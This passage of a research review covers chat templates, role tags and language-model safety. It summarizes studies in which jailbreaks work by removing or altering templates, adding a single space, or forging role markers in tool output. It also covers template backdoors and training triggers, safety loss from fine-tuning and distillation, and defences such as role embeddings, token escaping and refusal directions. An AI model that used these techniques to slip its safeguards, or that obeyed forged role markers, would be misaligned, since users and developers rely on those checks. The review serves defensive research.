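|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 94.4% | (own) | 47.7% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
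| Mistral 7B | 76.0% | 89.2% | 87.1% | 34.8% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.6% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 82.9% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 34.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4% | 13.8% | (own) | 13.5% | 48.3% |

A model's safety is at least partly in its weights, although a popular claim places it entirely in the formatting. Without the template, refusals nearly vanished in Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but Llama 3 and Mistral still refused about a third of the requests and Llama 2 more than four-fifths. Some of these refusals may come from pre-training, since Kissane and colleagues found that base models refuse too, but pre-training also acts through the weights. The last column is also evidence against the claim, because Llama 3 had its complete template there and refused only 8% of the time. The template is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for refusal.

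The foreign templates are more informative about the mechanism. The Llama and Mistral models refused about as often with ChatML as with their own template, or more often, even though ChatML's markers are not special tokens for them. Like Yun and colleagues' results with look-alike markers, this rules out a trigger that depends on the exact tokens, but not one that responds to any dialogue layout. GPT-3.5, by contrast, refused no more often with Vicuna's template than with no template, as expected if its trigger is narrow.

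A missing refusal doesn't always mean compliance. Without its template, Vicuna used a refusal phrase in 9% of its answers, but a moderation model judged only 40% of the answers harmful. Many of the rest may have been nonsense or continuations of the request.

Both accounts can explain why a supplied opening works. Training may have taught the model to begin a refusal right after the assistant header, in which case the opening carries it past the point where it would have refused. Or, under the persona selection model, the opening may be evidence that this particular Assistant complies with such requests. The effect varied widely among hosted models. The same fixed opening raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 84% in Gemini Pro and from 0% to 24% in Claude 3 Opus.

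Jiang and colleagues also trained Vicuna on examples of these attacks. After five passes through the data, the rate of harmful answers had fallen from 40.4% to 2.6% without a template, but only from 37.9% to 33.3% with ChatML. At that stage, Vicuna seemed to be learning to refuse in one format at a time. Twenty passes brought both rates to zero but made Vicuna somewhat less helpful in general, with its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, falling from 6.28 to 6.02.

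### One added character

An even smaller change broke some models of that period. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, added a single space after the template and sent 100 harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 3% to 100% in Vicuna 7B and from 21% to 58% in Mistral 7B. It stayed at 0% in Llama 2 7B and reached 3% in Llama 3 8B. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and this rule matched manual judgements for 74 of 80 outputs.

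Lin and colleagues trace the effect of the added space to tokenization. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space on its own is rare in training text. When the researchers tokenized 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. Many of the chat models also began their answers with a number when the space was added, as if starting a list, and none did so without the space. A change in how the model identifies the speaker is an unlikely explanation, because a space carries no information about who is speaking.

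Llama 2 normally begins every answer with a space, which suggested that its fine-tuning had protected it from the attack. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, but added a space before each answer for one copy. The attack then succeeded 23% of the time on the copy trained with the added spaces and 99% of the time on the other. The copy trained with the added spaces was still vulnerable to punctuation marks.

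This is the clearest case of refusal depending on the exact token before the answer, as the direct-trigger account predicts. However, the affected models may still have represented the exchange as a harmful request to an assistant, and a push towards a numbered list at the first token could have overridden that representation's effect on the answer.

### What an automated search can show

In *TemplateFuzz*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the parts of the template using fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many altered inputs to find failures. A language model wrote replacements for parts of the template, and the search favoured versions that increased harmful answers while preserving accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Across 12 open models, attacks using the best template found for each model succeeded 90.5% of the time on average.

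The researchers also let the search change one part at a time in Llama 2 7B, for 100 rounds each. The table gives the success rate of the best template.

| Part changed | Type of change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | invented exchanges added | 60.4% |
| Cue to start answering | removed, or an affirmative opening added | 55.6% |
| Delimiters | replaced or removed | 55.2% |
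| System message | replaced with harmful instructions | 28.8% |
| Role names | swapped or removed | 27.3% |
| All five | combined | 95.6% |

Only the delimiters and role names are purely format. The other changes add words that a model could follow or treat as precedent, so the 95.6% doesn't measure dependence on format.

Deleting Llama 2's whole template gave attacks a success rate of only 28.9% in the same study, compared with 55.2% for changing the delimiters, so the search had found delimiters that worked better for an attacker than having none. An adversarial search keeps the most damaging of many attempts, so it can prove that a failure exists but not show what usually makes a model refuse. The average effect of randomly chosen delimiters would be better evidence of what delimiters normally do. The ranking of the template's parts also depends on how well the language model wrote replacements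 for each.

The search showed that refusal can fail without a broad loss of ability. In the six models where Shen and colleagues reported both measures, the best template changed accuracy on the general-knowledge questions by at most 2.75 percentage points. By contrast, removing the template from Llama 3 8B reduced its accuracy by 30 points.

Without a template, the attack success rate ranged from 6% in Qwen2.5-7B to 73% in DeepSeek-7B. Low rates here are weaker evidence of continued refusal than low rates in *ChatBug*, because Shen and colleagues counted meaningless output as a failed attack. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also fell by 23 points, so it may sometimes have failed to comply because it didn't understand the request.

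Hidden instructions in template files are a separate problem. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied downloaded model files whose templates insert an instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. In one test the instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, and average accuracy across 18 models fell from 90% to 15%. The attack relies on ordinary instruction-following, so it isn't evidence about role tags.

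### Role markers imitated in untrusted text

Someone who writes a web page or an email can't change the template of the model that reads it, but they can include text that looks like part of one. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this form of prompt injection on nine models. In six open models, imitating the model's own template raised the average attack success rate from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent, which checks whether a model calls the attacker's tool. On AgentDojo, which runs complete tasks, the rate rose from 5% to 32%.

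Injected instructions usually worked much better in the model's own template than in a foreign one. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57% of them in its own format and at most 0.3% in any other. Qwen3 followed 39% in its own format and 36% in Kimi-K2's similar one, but only 3% to 11% in the others. Even with a tenth of the template's characters randomly changed, the attack was more effective than plain text. The markers therefore have to resemble the model's own but don't have to match them exactly.

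These comparisons change both the text and its tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, kept the text identical. Depending on the server's settings, a marker typed into a web page can reach the model as either one special token or several ordinary ones. In the special-token version, the researchers split ordinary words elsewhere in the prompt so that both versions of the forged template had the same number of tokens. The table shows how often each attack made the model call a harmful tool, in 400 cases per model.

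| Model | Special tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

In three models, most of the effect came from the special tokens. In Qwen3-8B, most of it came from the text, but this depended on the model's written reasoning. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed that reasoning, the success rate fell to 35.8% with ordinary tokens and rose slightly with special tokens. Qwen3-8B thus seems able to make the same mistake in two ways. It can infer from the text that a new turn has begun, which resembles the represented-situation account, or it can respond to the special token without reasoning first.

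The special token could be strong evidence about the speaker rather than a direct trigger. In a further experiment on Llama 3.1, the researchers left the tokens in place and replaced only the embedding at each marker. The success rate was 98.4% with the embedding of the nearest ordinary token, 96.1% with that of a special token with a different function, and 58.4% with the average embedding of the marker's ordinary pieces. Llama 3.1 may therefore be detecting something as coarse as the presence of template structure, rather than representing a particular speaker.

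### Where recent models stand

Newer models remain vulnerable when forged markers surround text that sounds like a user. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) measured how often models carried out AgentDojo's malicious tasks when the request came from a real user and when it came from a forged user message in a tool's output.

| Model | Real user | Forged user |
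|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

In a simpler environment with harmless tasks, the forged message succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The attacker in these tests could insert any text, unfiltered, so these are not failure rates for finished products.

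If a model mistook forged user text for the user's own, we would expect nearly equal rates for real and forged users. The model still declines many of the tasks, as it would if the user had asked. But a learned habit of treating whatever follows a user marker as a request would give the same result. Edelman and colleagues found better evidence by asking models which parts of a conversation came from a tool. The models misattributed a passage from a tool only when it contained an injection that had also changed their behaviour. One mistaken representation would explain both errors. But when the forged text also included instructions for answering questions about its source, the attack still worked, and Gemma 4 31B almost never misattributed the passage. A model's answer about who is speaking can therefore differ from the representation that guides its actions.

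Different models also rely on different cues. In a test that covered only whether models could identify the source of a passage, Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the wording was misleading, but often wrong when forged markers surrounded random web text. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading wording than with forged markers. Gemini's results fit better with markers acting as a trigger, although a model that represents the speaker could also give markers too much weight.

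### Defences on the input side

The standard defence is to encode any special token found in untrusted text as ordinary text. Hugging Face's tokenizers offer this as an option, but vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, leaves it off by default. The option also covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, Zhan and colleagues found 255 whose configurations don't declare the tokens that mark tool calls or tool results. Even when the defence covered every marker, searching for alternative spellings of the markers brought the attack to within 2 to 12 percentage points of its original success rate.

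Hosted services usually control the template, so users can't remove or replace it. This is why Jiang and colleagues couldn't run their format changes on Gemini or Claude. Users can still imitate the template, as the results for recent models show.

Filters try to remove forged markers before the model reads them. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules to delete forged role labels and template turns from tool output, and still trusts only the user's first message. Exact-match rules can miss the slightly altered markers that Chang and colleagues tested. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes a common kind of general-purpose escaping that rewrites angle brackets but leaves square brackets and colons unchanged, so it disrupts the role markers of only some model families.

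In Chang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 and Grok-3, reminders in the prompt did little to reduce attacks. Separate detectors reduced them but also blocked so much legitimate tool output that the models completed fewer tasks. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic uses linear probes on Claude Opus 5's activations to flag injected instructions.

Developers can also train a model to resist forged messages, but it may learn to resist only the kinds of forgery it was trained on. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to identify the source of a passage correctly despite misleading wording. It succeeded on new examples of that type but still got the source wrong when the passage contained forged markers in Qwen's own format. Training against forged markers gave no protection against misleading wording either. This suggests that neither kind of training taught the model to track the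 real speaker, since that should have helped with both.

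## Changing the format during training

The experiments so far changed the input to a finished model. Changing the format during training can show how a behaviour becomes tied to a format. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a chat template, it lost accuracy on bare instructions. For safety, though, a mismatch between the format used in training and the one used afterwards can be an advantage.

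### Fine-tuning under one template and testing under another

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked whether this loss of safety depends on the template. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on grade-school mathematics problems under each of five templates, then tested each model under all five. Two templates were plain text, and three used Llama's chat markers. Of those three, one used the markers alone, one added the standard wording of the Alpaca instruction dataset, and one added Meta's safety prompt, a system message that tells the model to be helpful, honest and safe.

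The researchers sent each model 400 direct harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates for the three chat templates.

| Fine-tuned with | Tested with markers only | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Markers only | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
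| Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

The safety prompt worked well on models that had not seen it during fine-tuning, but the model that had seen it was less safe with the prompt than with the markers alone. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it afterwards. This lowers accuracy slightly. The model fine-tuned with only the markers solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems when tested with the safety prompt, compared with 33.5% for the model that had the prompt during both fine-tuning and testing.

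The same change of procedure also reduced the attack success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 27.0% to 4.5%, and for Llama fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, from 21.5% to 2.5%. On a medical dataset both rates were below 4%, so there was little room for improvement. Adding 2,483 examples of refusals to the mathematics data nearly eliminated compliance with direct harmful requests under any template. But the model still complied with 12 of 100 harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems when the safety prompt was present in both fine-tuning and testing, compared with 4 when it was present only in testing.

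A safety prompt is content, however, so most of these results are weak evidence about role tags. Comparing plain-text templates with chat markers comes closer to isolating format. A model fine-tuned on a minimal plain-text template complied with 40.1% of the harmful requests in plain text and 7.8% inside the chat markers. For a model fine-tuned with the markers, the rates were 34.1% and 11.0%. Matching the training format to the test format therefore raised compliance by 3 to 6 points, while changing the test format shifted it by 23 to 32 points. Fine-tuning tied the loss of safety much more closely to the safety prompt than to the chat markers.

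On the direct-trigger account, fine-tuning paired the safety prompt with helpful answers until the prompt no longer triggered caution. If the trigger were the prompt's exact wording, a different safety prompt should still have worked. But safety still dropped noticeably when Lyu and colleagues tried two others, a shortened version of Meta's prompt and one from another model family. The model seems to have learned something about safety prompts in general, which is easier to explain if it represents what these prompts have in common. The researchers say the mechanism is not well understood.

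Developers can also build a trigger deliberately. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes *BackdoorAlign*, a method that puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before examples of safe answers and mixes these examples into a customer's fine-tuning data. The provider then adds the same prefix to every request. Eleven of the prefixed examples were enough to restore safety to nearly its original level. Random tokens have no earlier association with safety, so the prefix is about as close to a pure direct trigger as training can get. But it might still work by reviving the model's existing representation of a cautious assistant.

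Harmful behaviour can also depend on format, even when the format has no role tags. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions when the questions were laid out like a small web application, a format that resembled their training data. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned in both formats.

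### Distillation with and without chat tokens

In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. Budathoki and colleagues studied how the template affects this process in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026). Their students were instruct models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, which already refused many harmful requests. The researchers distilled each student on about 11,000 harmless instructions and answers, either in its own chat template or in a format without chat tokens, and then tested it in the chat template.

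The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, in that order.

| Student | Before distillation | Distilled without chat tokens | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% / 12.2% | 27.4% / 29.8% | 30.9% / 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% / 11.6% | 19.2% / 14.3% | 51.4% / 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36.3% / 17.7% | 34.9% / 17.8% | 41.0% / 30.8% |

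Every student became less safe when distilled with the chat template. The largest increase in unsafe behavior was Gemma's on SORRY-Bench, at 35.3 points, compared with 3.1 points without chat tokens. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. With the chat template, Llama's increase was 4.1 points on one set and 27.6 on the other. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can appear to improve or reduce safety depending on the benchmark and judge.

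The format without chat tokens introduced the task in a sentence and put the labels "Instruction" and "Response" around it, while Qwen's chat template added a system message. The two conditions therefore differed in wording as well as in special tokens.

The safer students may simply have learned less that carried over to the chat template. Their answers in that template also improved less. On a measure of word overlap with reference answers, Gemma's score rose from 22.4 to 23.6 after training without chat tokens and to 30.2 after training with them. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation based on a comparison with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But some of those results seem to mix fractions with percentages, and one figure differs between two tables, so the comparison can't settle the question.

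Tests in the other format support the simple explanation. The next table shows how many points each student's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose or fell compared with the undistilled student in the same test format.

| Student | Distilled without chat tokens, tested with | Distilled without, tested without | Distilled with chat tokens, tested with | Distilled with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
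| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.6 | +15.5 | +4.1 | +19.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.1 | +21.1 | +35.3 | +51.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.4 | +12.7 | +4.7 | +9.2 |

Distillation without chat tokens damaged safety, but on this benchmark the damage appeared mainly when the students were also tested without those tokens, so a test that used only the chat template would not detect it. Distillation with the chat template damaged safety in both formats, and the damage was even larger without the chat tokens. If the students had only learned to comply after particular chat tokens, removing those tokens should have removed the damage.

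### When the teacher and student use different formats

The teacher and the student can each read the training text in either format. Budathoki and colleagues tested all four combinations on Llama and Gemma. The table gives the increase in attack success rate in points, with SORRY-Bench first and HarmBench second.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
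| No chat tokens | No chat tokens | +0.6 / +17.6 | +3.1 / +2.7 |
| No chat tokens | Chat template | −0.4 / −0.7 | +0.9 / +0.9 |
| Chat template | No chat tokens | +1.6 / +1.3 | +2.3 / +1.2 |
| Chat template | Chat template | +4.1 / +27.6 | +35.3 / +8.0 |

The largest increases came when both models used the chat template. Giving it only to the student raised the rates by at most 2.3 points. This suggests an interaction between the two formats rather than an effect of the student's alone, although the researchers conclude that the student's template is the main cause. Llama's other large increase, on HarmBench, came when neither model used chat tokens, so matching formats may matter more than the chat template itself.

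A teacher reading a different format may give the student a less useful target, so the mismatched students might have stayed safe because they learned little from the teacher. Usefulness scores for these students would help test this, but the comparison covers only their safety.

Budathoki and colleagues also computed each student's refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, as Kissane and colleagues had done. After distillation without chat tokens, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original student's. After distillation with the chat template, the similarity was 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. In Gemma, the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the direction also fell by about half.

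The shift in direction is weaker evidence about refusal than it looks. The harmless requests came from the same dataset the researchers used for distillation, so part of the shift may reflect how the students learned to process that dataset. The researchers also measured activations only inside the chat template, where the students distilled without chat tokens had changed least. Llama kept 0.97 similarity when distilled without chat tokens, even though its attack success rate on HarmBench more than doubled.

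Interventions on 40 harmful requests gave some evidence that the direction affects refusal. Adding the original direction to the students distilled without chat tokens reduced harmful answers in all three families. Removing the direction from the students distilled with the template increased harmful answers in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, removing it reduced harmful answers, but 9 of the 40 answers became repetitive or wandered off topic. The interventions did not test whether the change in direction caused the difference between the two training formats.

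Students distilled with the template were still 6 to 9 points less safe on HarmBench than the original models when tested without the tokens that mark the start of the text and the ends of turns. Removing the role tags at test time shrank this gap from 27.6 points to 2.4 for Llama but left it at about 8 for Gemma. Llama's loss of safety may therefore depend on role tags, but removing them also made the original Llama model less safe, which accounts for part of the smaller gap.

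When half the training examples used the chat template, Gemma gained about nine-tenths of the extra usefulness of full chat formatting but also about two-thirds of the extra harmful compliance, so mixing the two formats was not an easy compromise.

### Learning to tell the system from the user

Lyu and Budathoki changed the format while training a model on something else. Other developers train models directly on roles, so that they follow the system message and ignore conflicting commands from a user. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, point out that the attacks used in training and testing usually both appear in the user's message. A model can therefore do well by learning to recognize attacks wherever they appear, without learning the roles.

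They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on this kind of data and gave it system messages with instructions to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They then added a sentence with instructions to ignore the constraints and give the user what they asked for. They put this sentence either in the user's message, where the model should disregard it, or in the system message, where it carries the developer's authority.

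| Model | Refused, sentence in user message | Refused, sentence in system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before this fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after this fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The fine-tuned model had become less sensitive to the role. A system message that sets a rule and then cancels it is somewhat odd, so the model isn't clearly wrong to refuse. Still, training on roles should have made it more sensitive to them.

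To find out what models learn instead, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. In each, the system message set a task, and the user's message could be read either as material for the task or as a separate request. If the task was to classify questions, for instance, the user might write "What if humans could live forever?", and the right answer was "Hypothetical". They tested the models on quite different inputs, attacks that tried to make a password checker grant access or reveal its instructions. The table shows how often each model withstood these attacks.

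| Attack | Original instruct model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarise the instructions | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore the instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, reveal the instructions | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, grant access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

(Wang and colleagues call the first model "base", but it is already an instruct model.)

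A simple attack suggested that the gains in the middle column came from a shortcut rather than from learning roles. When a user asked the model to check the grammar of "Access Granted" and output the sentence if it was correct, the model complied. Grammar checking resembled the tasks that system messages had set in the training data, so the model may have identified instructions by the type of task. To test this, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. If the model had relied on the tags, it should have changed which text it obeyed, but its answers stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data produced the improvement in the last column.

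That model had a second shortcut. It resisted attacks well when the password instruction came first in the system message, but much less well when general advice, such as to be truthful, came before it. Putting such advice after the instruction did less harm. In one test, adding advice before the instruction reduced the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%.

The advice might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues varied distance alone. They first inserted nearly empty tokens before the instruction. Then they left the text alone and changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. In both cases, as the instruction moved farther from the start, the model gradually stopped giving it priority. The model had apparently learned to prioritize the earliest text rather than everything under the system tag.

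These shortcuts are reasonable inferences from the training data, where the task type or an early position predicted the role as well as the tag did. A model could represent "this is a system instruction" based on position, or it could have learned to obey the first command without representing who gave it. Either way, it could learn to give the right answers without using the tag.

### A gap in the position numbers

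More training examples can remove a known shortcut, but the model may find another. Wang and colleagues therefore made the difference between roles easier to detect. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. They gave it position

k + 1 + d,

with d equal to 256 or 512, and numbered the remaining user tokens consecutively from there. The order within each message stays the same, but a large gap separates the roles. They then fine-tuned the models with these numbers.

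On the original training data, this raised the rate at which Llama resisted attempts to reveal its instructions from 33% to 62%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 70% to 92%. The gains against attempts to gain access were smaller, from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma. Llama's success against the Gandalf summary attack fell slightly, from 90% to 85%. Training the embeddings of the role tags' special tokens as well, without a gap, changed no score by more than 5 points.

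The gap also made the models more robust when other text came before the main instruction, and accuracy with ordinary password inputs stayed within two points of normal fine-tuning. The gap gives every token a second sign of its role, one that the developer's software controls and an attacker can't type, but it doesn't teach the model to depend on tags.

### Marking the role on every token

A role tag marks a message only at its edges, so the model has to carry that information to every token in between. Developers can instead mark each token directly. Wu et al. (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector for the token's role to its usual embedding:

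eₜ = E_token(xₜ) + E_role(rₜ),

where xₜ is the token and rₜ is its role, such as system, user or data. The two embedding tables learn during instruction tuning. Wu et al. report average gains in robust accuracy of up to 15.75% and 18.68% on two sets of benchmarks.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by 90 degrees, turning (a, b) into (−b, a). This gives the same word different embeddings in instructions and in documents, without adding parameters to learn. They fine-tuned six base models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. Their comparison models had special tokens around instructions and data, plus a prompt explaining which was which.

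The main test put an unrelated instruction either in the instructions, where a model should follow it, or in the data, where the model should ignore it. Rotation improved the separation score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). It also reduced the average success rate of attacks hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but made no difference against a set of attacks typed by users. Learned role vectors gave no consistent improvement over special tokens in these experiments, which had no adversarial training.

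Zverev and colleagues checked that the rotation caused the difference by removing it only from the planted instruction. The model then followed that instruction almost twice as often, although the words and tags were the same, so the rotation affects behaviour directly. They also found that a direction for "this is an instruction" was active on 39% of the planted tokens in the ordinary model and 15% in the rotated one. This could mean that the rotation changes how the model represents the text's role. But they found the direction using examples in which the data tokens were already rotated, so the direction may partly detect the rotation itself.

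A mark added only at the start can also fade in later layers. With learned role vectors, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at first, but by the later layers it was only about as accurate as it was on the ordinary model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no such vectors. The model's activations for instructions and user text differed most at layer 8 and became more alike afterwards.

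Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a separate learned role vector at every layer. They compared this with special tokens and with role vectors added only at the input, giving each method the same training, which included examples of attacks. All three methods kept attack success rates at or below 1% against handwritten attacks. The methods differed against an automated attack that uses the model's weights to search for an effective string of tokens. The table shows this attack's success rates after preference training, which teaches the model to prefer the right answer over the one the attacker wants.

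| Model | Special tokens | Role vector at input | Role vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

So special tokens worked well enough against familiar kinds of attack once the models had been trained on such attacks. Role vectors at the input helped two models and hurt the third, which may partly explain why studies disagree about them.

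In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) leaves the original model unchanged and trains small networks that edit the activations of marked tokens at every layer except the first. The edit depends on what the activation already contains, unlike a fixed role vector. Penman compared this overlay with other methods on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same training data. In the table, Separation measures how well the model ignored instructions planted in data, and the next column shows how often it still followed the same instructions when they came from the proper source.

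| Method | Separation | Proper instructions followed | TensorTrust attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning, no marker | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuning, special tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning, text markers | 97.4% | 80.3% | 12.2% |
| Fixed vector at each layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning without any marker produced almost perfect separation, as expected from Wang and colleagues' argument, but the model ignored over a third of the instructions it should have followed. Adding special tokens helped only slightly. The vectors and the overlay avoided this problem, partly because they don't change how the model handles unmarked text, whereas fine-tuning changes how it handles all text. Their advantage therefore doesn't come only from marking every token.

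The separation test also resembles Penman's training data, and this similarity favours all the trained methods. On TensorTrust, whose attacks are unlike anything in that data, the overlay still let through fewer than a fifth as many attacks as the unprotected model. An automated search with access to the weights did much better, defeating the overlay on 72% of 50 test items. That fell to 14% after Penman trained the overlay against such attacks.

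## What activations at the template tokens carry

Added role vectors and rotations give tokens extra information about their role. Even under an ordinary template, though, some tokens come to carry information that their own words don't supply. Take two conversations that differ only in the user's request, one asking how to make a bomb and the other how to read a book. At the opening user tag, the model's activations are identical in both, because they can't depend on later tokens. In the template region they can differ, and since the words there never change, any difference must come from the rest of the input. (The length of a request also shifts the positions of the tokens after it, so careful experiments compare requests of equal length.)

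The last template token matters most, because the model predicts the first word of the answer from that token's final state. Any information from the request that affects that word has to reach this position, either directly from the request's tokens or through the template tokens in between.

### Refusal directions

The refusal directions in earlier sections come from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer and each token of the template region, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They kept the difference r that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added. To remove it, they replaced each activation h with h − (r̂·h) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, at all layers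 and all tokens. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while adding r made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues looked for candidate directions only in the template region and intervened at every token, so their result doesn't establish that refusal forms in that region. It's also unclear what r represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the subtraction could have found a direction for either "this request is harmful" or "I will refuse".

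The last token in the region is usually the best place to find the direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which used the same selection method, took the direction from that token in five of seven base and post-trained models.

### How much of refusal passes through the region

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal depends more on the template region than on the request itself. They used the instruct versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens.

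They began with attention. For each attention head, let α(R) be the total attention weight that the last token gives to a region R, averaged over requests. The attention shift is

δ(R) = α(R) on harmful requests − α(R) on harmless requests.

Most of the heads with large shifts in attention gave more weight to the template region and less to the request when the request was harmful. In one head of Llama 3 8B, the last token attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the header when the request was harmful. Attention weights add up to 1, so the increase in one region and the decrease in the other are largely one finding. The weights don't show what information a head moves or whether the answer depends on it.

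Activation patching addresses the second problem. Leong and colleagues gave the model a harmful request, replaced some activations a with their values from the harmless partner, and measured the indirect effect:

IE = m(harmful request, with a from the harmless one) − m(harmful request).

Here the compliance score m is the projection of the last token's final state onto the average difference between harmless and harmful requests. It separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy in cross-validation. Each effect is divided by the size of the original gap between the two requests, so a full effect would make the harmful request score like the harmless one.

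They replaced value vectors, which hold the information an attention head passes on from each earlier token. They patched either the request's tokens or the template tokens before the last one, starting with the heads that mattered most. Patching just a few heads in the template region had a large effect. Patching the request's tokens changed little, and in most models a wide gap remained however many heads they patched. During that patching, the template tokens still held the information that had already reached them from the harmful request. So the last token seems to get most of what determines refusal indirectly, through the template tokens before it.

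The compliance score covers only the start of an answer, so Leong and colleagues also let the models write full answers to harmful requests from HarmBench while they replaced the template region's value vectors in a proportion of the heads. The models complied about as often as under three established jailbreaks, or more often, and the difference was largest in the two Llama 3 models. This result also suggests that those heads don't carry the whole content of the request. If they did, a model given the values for a question about books should have written about books. It complied with the harmful request instead, so the topic must have reached the answer by another route.

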